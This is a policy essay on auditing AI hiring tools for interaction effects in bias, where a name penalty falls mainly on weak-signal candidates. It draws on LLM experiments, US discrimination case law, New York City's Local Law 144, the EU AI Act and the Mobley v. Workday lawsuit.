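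An auditor can search freely for the subgroup with the largest gap and then test that gap on new data. This is easier with a language model than with past applicants, because the auditor can generate new profiles and names for just that subgroup. The gap will usually shrink in the second test, since a search tends to pick subgroups that scored low partly by chance. To show that the subgroup's treatment is an interaction, the auditor also has to compare its score with the score expected from adding its separate penalties, as Rahul and colleagues did.

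### Design choices that change the answer

Even a large, carefully corrected audit can mislead if it changes more than the demographic cue. Keita and colleagues found a gender gap that came partly from descriptive words. They measured the words' contribution by combining each name line (name, title and pronouns) with each set of words. The table shows the effect on estimated salary when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter.

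| Model | Male rather than female name line | Male-coded rather than female-coded words | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

An auditor who changed the name line and the descriptive words together would conclude that GPT-4o-mini favours men, although the male name line did not raise its estimates. Varying the two separately, in a two-by-two design, avoids this mistake and also shows whether the same words raise the estimate more for a man than for a woman. That interaction was significant only for Mistral in the ordinary recruiter role. An audit of weak signals needs the same design, with levels of experience or reputation in place of the descriptive words.

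The measured gap also depends on whether models compare CVs or rate them separately. Rozado had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a male name and one with a female name, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model showed a statistically significant preference for women. When the same models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no model showed a statistically significant gap.

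By a rough calculation, a score gap that small would give women only about 52% to 54% of the paired choices. The direct comparison therefore seems to have increased the preference, or at least revealed one that the ratings were too coarse to show. The experiment shows that an auditor who tests only single scores can miss bias in a tool that compares candidates directly, a possibility that Malt's ranking experiment also raised. It doesn't show whether the preference changes for weak candidates, because the two CVs in each pair were of similar quality.

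The answer format also mattered when Karvonen and Marks added company details to their prompts. With a description of Meta's culture, and when answering only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered interviews to Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than to White candidates. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10%. (That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) The auditor should therefore use the employer's actual prompt, answer format and cutoff, and repeat the audit when any of them changes.

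### Repairing an interaction

The obvious repair is to add a group's average gap back to its scores, but this leaves the interaction untouched. In the invented example from earlier, with half of the pool weak, adding 3 points to everyone in group B gives:

| | Strong signal | Weak signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Group B before | 79 | 55 | 67 |
| Group B after | 82 | 58 | 70 |
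| Gap before | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Gap after | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The interaction is still −4. Weak candidates from group B still score below weak candidates from group A, and strong candidates from group A now score below strong candidates from group B. An audit that compared only group averages would miss both gaps. Adding 1 point to group B's strong candidates and 5 to its weak ones instead would close them. But the employer would have to know each candidate's group and adjust scores by group, which employment law may prohibit.

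Removing names avoids that problem but leaves other cues. Tan and colleagues wrote résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women. Models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Languages revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities mostly revealed gender. When the researchers removed the languages along with the other details, Gemini 3 Flash's score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect.

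The details also affected decisions. When each version competed against the same résumé without those details, the win rates of the best-treated and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men most often ranked first, while Indian and Malay candidates tended to rank lowest. Relevant skills could explain some of this gap, since a robotics club may suggest technical ability. But in a separate test where only the stated language differed, the Chinese-associated version won most often with all four models, even though none of the jobs required a particular language.

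The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés would probably reveal less. But candidates with little work experience often fill their résumés with clubs and volunteering, so anonymisation may protect them least. Weak candidates could then still face a larger penalty.

Another option is the edit that Karvonen and Marks made to the model's internal state. If v is the list of numbers that makes up that state at one layer, u is the direction for race or gender, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit replaces v with

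v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the candidate's position along the direction. After the edit, every candidate has the same position, b.

In the two-group equation, this resembles setting *group* to ½ for everyone, which gives

score = (α + θ/2) + (β + λ/2)·weak

All strong candidates in the invented example would then score 79.5 and all weak ones 57.5. Unlike adding 3 points to group B, the edit would in principle remove the interaction as well as the average gap. This assumes the model uses the same direction for strong and weak candidates. If it represented "Arabic-named newcomer" in some other way, part of the interaction could remain.

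Karvonen and Marks reported average gaps in interview rates and did not separate strong résumés from weak ones, so this prediction remains untested. The edit only slightly reduced the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Two of the four models lost less than half a point, and the other two, both Gemma-3 models, lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. However, the edit requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial model over the internet normally doesn't have.

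An employer without that access could take the problematic signal out of the prompt. If Malt removed reputation from the profiles that Gemini reads, then subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of candidates with no projects, the penalty would be the same for every name. But with less information about each candidate, the model might rely more on names when it judges experience or skills, so the auditor would have to run the whole test again on the new prompt.

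## Should fairness audits be required to test interactions?

An employer has little reason to run an interaction test, or to repeat it after every change to the prompt, unless a law or a client requires it. The argument for a legal requirement has four premises:

1. An employer owes equal treatment to each candidate, not only to each group on average.
2. A model can treat two groups equally on average and still treat one of them worse in a particular situation, such as when a candidate has no reputation.
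3. A comparison of averages cannot show this.
4. A planned test of a few interactions can show it, at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, any law that requires fairness audits should require them to test interactions. Critics can hardly deny that masking is possible, since it follows from arithmetic, but they can dispute that it matters, that employers owe candidates anything more than fair averages, or that requiring audits to look for it would do more good than harm.

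### What an employer owes each candidate

In the Malt estimates, Gemini scored an Arabic-named junior with a strong reputation 0.045 points higher than his European-named counterpart, and an experienced Arabic-named newcomer 0.094 points lower than his. The junior's gain helps bring the average difference close to zero, but the newcomer still receives a lower score because of his name.

The US Supreme Court has twice refused to let good treatment of some members of a group excuse bad treatment of others. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), Ida Phillips had applied to be an assembly trainee. The company told her it did not accept applications from women with preschool-age children, although it employed men with children of that age. The company would have passed an audit that compared only the average hiring rates of women and men. Women made up 70% to 75% of applicants and 75% to 80%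 of the people hired, so at the midpoints of those ranges a woman was about 1.3 times as likely as a man to get the job. The penalty was an interaction because it fell only on women with young children, so parenthood played the role that a weak professional signal can play in candidate scoring. The Court held that the company could not have one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers.

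The justices sent the case back instead of ruling outright for Phillips, so that the company could try to prove that young children interfered more with a woman's work than with a man's.

*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) is closer to automated screening because it involved a cutoff. Connecticut required state employees to pass a written test before it would consider them for promotion to supervisor, and 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of White candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates who had passed than of the White candidates who had passed. Overall, it promoted 22.9% of Black candidates and 13.5% of White candidates, and it offered this "bottom line" as its defence. The Court rejected the defence by five votes to four, because the law protects individual employees and promoting some Black candidates did not help those who had failed the test.

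Justice Powell objected in dissent that the complaint relied on group pass rates, so it made little sense to ignore the group's final result. The same objection could be made to an interaction-aware audit, which also needs many candidates to find a gap. But the gap can still harm individual candidates, just as a drug's side effect harms individual patients even though a trial needs many patients to detect it.

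Both cases involved large barriers: a flat refusal in one and a 25-point gap in pass rates in the other. They don't settle how small a difference must be before an employer may ignore it.

A harder objection is that candidates with the same stated signals may not be equal. If Arabic-named newcomers did complete fewer projects, for whatever reason, a model that scored them slightly lower would be practicing statistical discrimination, but its inference would be accurate. The Supreme Court considered a similarly accurate inference in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court ruled the extra charge unlawful, since many individual women do not outlive the average man.

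Nobody has shown that the models' inferences are accurate. An employer who worries about newcomers could ask all of them for a reference, which is better evidence than a first name. Under an audit of conditional gaps, the employer could still reward experience or reputation as heavily as it likes, provided that they count the same for everyone.

The duty also protects members of majority groups. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that they need no stronger evidence of discrimination than anyone else. Many recent models favour women and Black candidates on average, so some of the gaps auditors find will disadvantage men or White candidates.

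### Hundredths of a point

The best reason not to require tests for interactions is that the effects are small. The published interactions for names at Malt were no more than about 0.07 points. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a disabled candidate's chance against an otherwise identical rival was only about one percentage point lower when neither had experience. The order of the résumés seems to do more damage, since the models that Rozado tested picked the first one nearly two-thirds of the time. A regulator who could require only one fix should probably start with this order effect.

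But résumé order hurts different people each time, while a name penalty affects the same person in every application. Suppose an experienced Arabic-named newcomer applies for 100 projects whose cutoffs admit 10% of comparable European-named candidates. Under the earlier assumptions about how scores spread, he would make between seven and eight shortlists instead of ten. The loss is real, though hardly ruinous, and he can't avoid it by applying elsewhere if every client uses the same model.

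Small effects also add up across many applicants. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to plaintiffs suing the software company Workday, employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting system in 2024. An effect that changed one outcome in 10,000 would change more than 35,000 outcomes in a system of that size.

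The published effects come from a few models, jobs and signals, so an employer can't use them to determine how its own tool scores its applicants. A test that can detect a gap of 0.07 points can easily detect a gap of 0.7 points.

The small effects do count against a duty to eliminate every gap that an auditor can detect. A sensible rule would set a minimum, such as a difference of 2 percentage points in pass rates at the employer's real cutoff, and exempt smaller gaps. The minimum should apply to the conditional gap, not to λ, because a negative λ may only shrink a group's advantage.

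### Black women at General Motors

An employer can exclude only people with a particular combination of race and sex while its averages by race and by sex both look acceptable. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged the company's practice of laying off its newest workers first. According to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, General Motors had not hired Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoffs.

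The trial court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were White. It suggested that the plaintiffs pursue their race claim in a separate lawsuit against the company. It refused to consider race and sex together, and warned of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), Crenshaw argued that under the court's reasoning, the law protected Black women only when their experience matched that of White women or Black men. She accepted that race and sex discrimination sometimes add up, but wrote that Black women also face discrimination as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Statisticians would call the first case additive and the second an interaction.

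In 1977, the appeals court declined to fully endorse the trial court's reasoning on race and sex. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a different appeals court ruled that discrimination against Black women can exist even when an employer treats Black men and White women fairly.

Extending the argument from Black women to Arabic-named newcomers takes a further step, because newcomers to a freelance platform have no shared history of exclusion and no law protects them as a group. But Phillips's claim required only that the company treated mothers and fathers differently, not that parents had special protection. A model might similarly treat Arabic-named and European-named newcomers differently.

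Averages for individual positions can reveal some of the gaps that pooled figures hide, as Bommasani and colleagues found. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that roughly 40,000 more applications would have moved forward if the tool had advanced the affected groups at the same rate as the most-favoured group. But an average for one position still combines newcomers and veterans.

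### Would a recruiter notice?

Human review of a model's recommendations protects candidates only if reviewers disagree with the model when it is wrong. Employers may cite such review as a safeguard. The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all four with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In the remaining scenarios, participants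 had chosen either both White men and one of the other two qualified candidates, or one White man and both of the others.

The researchers simulated the recommendations, so they could control the level of bias. They took the moderate level from tests of three real language models. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates and how often participants then favoured them, as estimated from 1,526 scenarios.

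| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favour White men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favour other men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only White men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Only other men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

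Without recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. They reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted total bias only slightly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were strongly influenced by those that favoured only non-White men for high-status jobs.

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues probably overstates how readily professional recruiters would follow an AI. The participants came from an online panel, and many had little hiring experience. They also had no strong reason to reject the AI's recommendations, since the four serious candidates were about equally good and following the AI was an easy way to choose among them. The experiment tested only recommendations, and Wilson and colleagues note that scores need a separate test.

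A conditional gap would be harder to notice than anything in this experiment. A recruiter who sees a newcomer with a score of 7.1 cannot know that the same profile would have scored 7.2 under another name. The candidate lacks completed projects, so the lower score looks reasonable. A recruiter who reads from the top of the ranking may never reach him.

Wilson and colleagues found that participants made less stereotypical choices after taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status. The change was about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Such training might make recruiters more careful, but it would not give them the comparison they need to spot an interaction.

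### False alarms and tests built to find nothing

The trial court's worry about permutations has a statistical parallel. Testing many subgroups produces false alarms, which could lead an employer to abandon a good model or face a lawsuit because of noise. This is a strong argument against requiring audits to search every subgroup, but a much weaker one against requiring a few planned tests, properly corrected for multiple comparisons.

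By the earlier estimates, testing for six planned interactions of 0.07 points would take at most about 29,000 scores, which would cost under $300 at one cent each. Choosing suitable names, having recruiters check the résumés and paying a statistician would cost far more. A small employer could not reasonably do all this for each vacancy, so most of the duty should fall on the company that sells the tool. That company could also give its test profiles to customers who write their own prompts or set their own cutoffs.

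If a mandatory test lets a company choose its own sample size and disclose only statistically significant interactions, the company's safest choice is a small sample, which is less likely to detect an interaction. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a confidence interval for every gap and a sample large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters.

### Repairing a gap without scoring by group

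If an audit finds that a model underrates Arabic-named newcomers, the employer may feel pressure to give those candidates extra points. That would treat candidates differently by group, and since 1991 US law has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, sex or national origin.

Discarding results can be unlawful too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it had acted on the basis of race without a strong basis for believing the exam was unlawful.

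However, the *Ricci* majority also said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. An auditor can work at that stage by using invented candidates. If the audit finds a gap, the employer can change the prompt, switch models or remove the reputation field for all applicants before the model scores any real people.

Some legal risk remains, particularly if an employer chooses one model over another because it selects more people from a certain group. A matched test instead checks whether a candidate's score stays the same when only the name changes. It sets no target for any group's share of the shortlist.

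On balance, there is a good case for requiring the seller of a scoring tool to test a few named interactions before release, publish the conditional gaps with their uncertainty intervals, and fix any gap above a stated minimum. The case for making every employer search every combination, or bring every interaction to zero, is weak.

### What Local Law 144 measures

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools, with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Such an audit would probably have exposed the exclusion of Black women at General Motors, which by Crenshaw's account hired none before 1964. It would have missed the policy at Martin Marietta, because the law does not require a breakdown by parenthood, experience or any other characteristic.

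Omitting interaction tests could hide an extreme disparity. Suppose 15% of male applicants and 15% of female applicants are newcomers, and a tool passes half of all men and half of the experienced women but rejects every female newcomer. The pass rate is 50% for men and 42.5% for women, so the impact ratio is 0.85, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

Auditors could add experience to the required categories, but this would soon leave little data in each group. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories already make 14 combinations, and splitting experience into two levels would double that to 28. The city's rule lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. Matched test profiles would avoid this problem, but the rule allows test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit.

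The law also sets no minimum ratio. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the rule defines this narrowly. The score must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer who gives the score the same weight as other factors may therefore not be covered. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that recruiters could still follow such a score closely.

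Enforcement has also been weak. Civil penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Adding interaction tests to the law would achieve little while employers can safely ignore it.

Elsewhere in the United States, policy is mixed. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, though the law prescribes no method. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes an April 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group.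 Private plaintiffs can still rely on that theory.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the companies that build and use hiring tools, rather than setting a ratio. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software among high-risk uses. Human involvement doesn't necessarily exempt a tool. For example, the Commission treats a system that ranks candidates for an employment agency's caseworkers as high-risk because its recommendations directly affect whom the agency refers to employers.

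These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses such as hiring, 16 months after the Act's general date of application.

The duty most relevant to interactions is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This wording covers conditional gaps as well as average ones, but it doesn't specify a statistical test, so a provider might well try to comply by comparing averages.

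Technical standards could settle the question, because the law presumes that a system complies if it meets them. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Adding a test of conditional gaps to a standard that is still in draft would be much easier than amending the Act again.

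artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, a new provision, allows providers to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This removes one practical obstacle to audits of real applicants, whose ethnicity or disability an employer often doesn't record. A correspondence experiment doesn't need such data because its candidates are invented.

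The Act also requires human oversight, and providers must help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system. That awareness may not be enough, because participants who distrusted the simulated recommendations still followed some of them.

### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* could help determine who is responsible in the United States when a hiring tool is biased. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023, saying he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software. BIN 1230 reports that the judge rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. According to Dunham, she also ruled that the law can treat Workday as an employer because it screens applicants on its clients' behalf. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools look only at qualifications.

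One early ruling comes close to the premise that an employer owes each candidate equal treatment. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court found this immaterial at that stage because the common injury was being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". The ruling did not decide whether the software had disadvantaged anyone.

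Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss an allegation that Workday's software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, a weak signal. This could happen without an interaction. If the software takes the same number of points from everyone with a gap, disabled applicants lose more as a group because illness has given more of them gaps. An audit that tested only interactions would miss this harm, so it should add to ordinary disparate-impact tests, not replace them.

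Courts also disagree about whether job applicants can bring the age claim. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. The judge in California allowed them, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of those people. It adds that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly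 500 that had not.

That comparison shows little either way, because most job applications fail everywhere, and similar stories of rejection can't show whether the software changed one group's chances by a few percentage points. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age at all because the data the parties exchanged contained no ages. Someone with access to the software could have tested for age bias before any of these people applied, by changing the graduation year on otherwise identical résumés with long and short work histories. Rejected applicants cannot run that test themselves. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.
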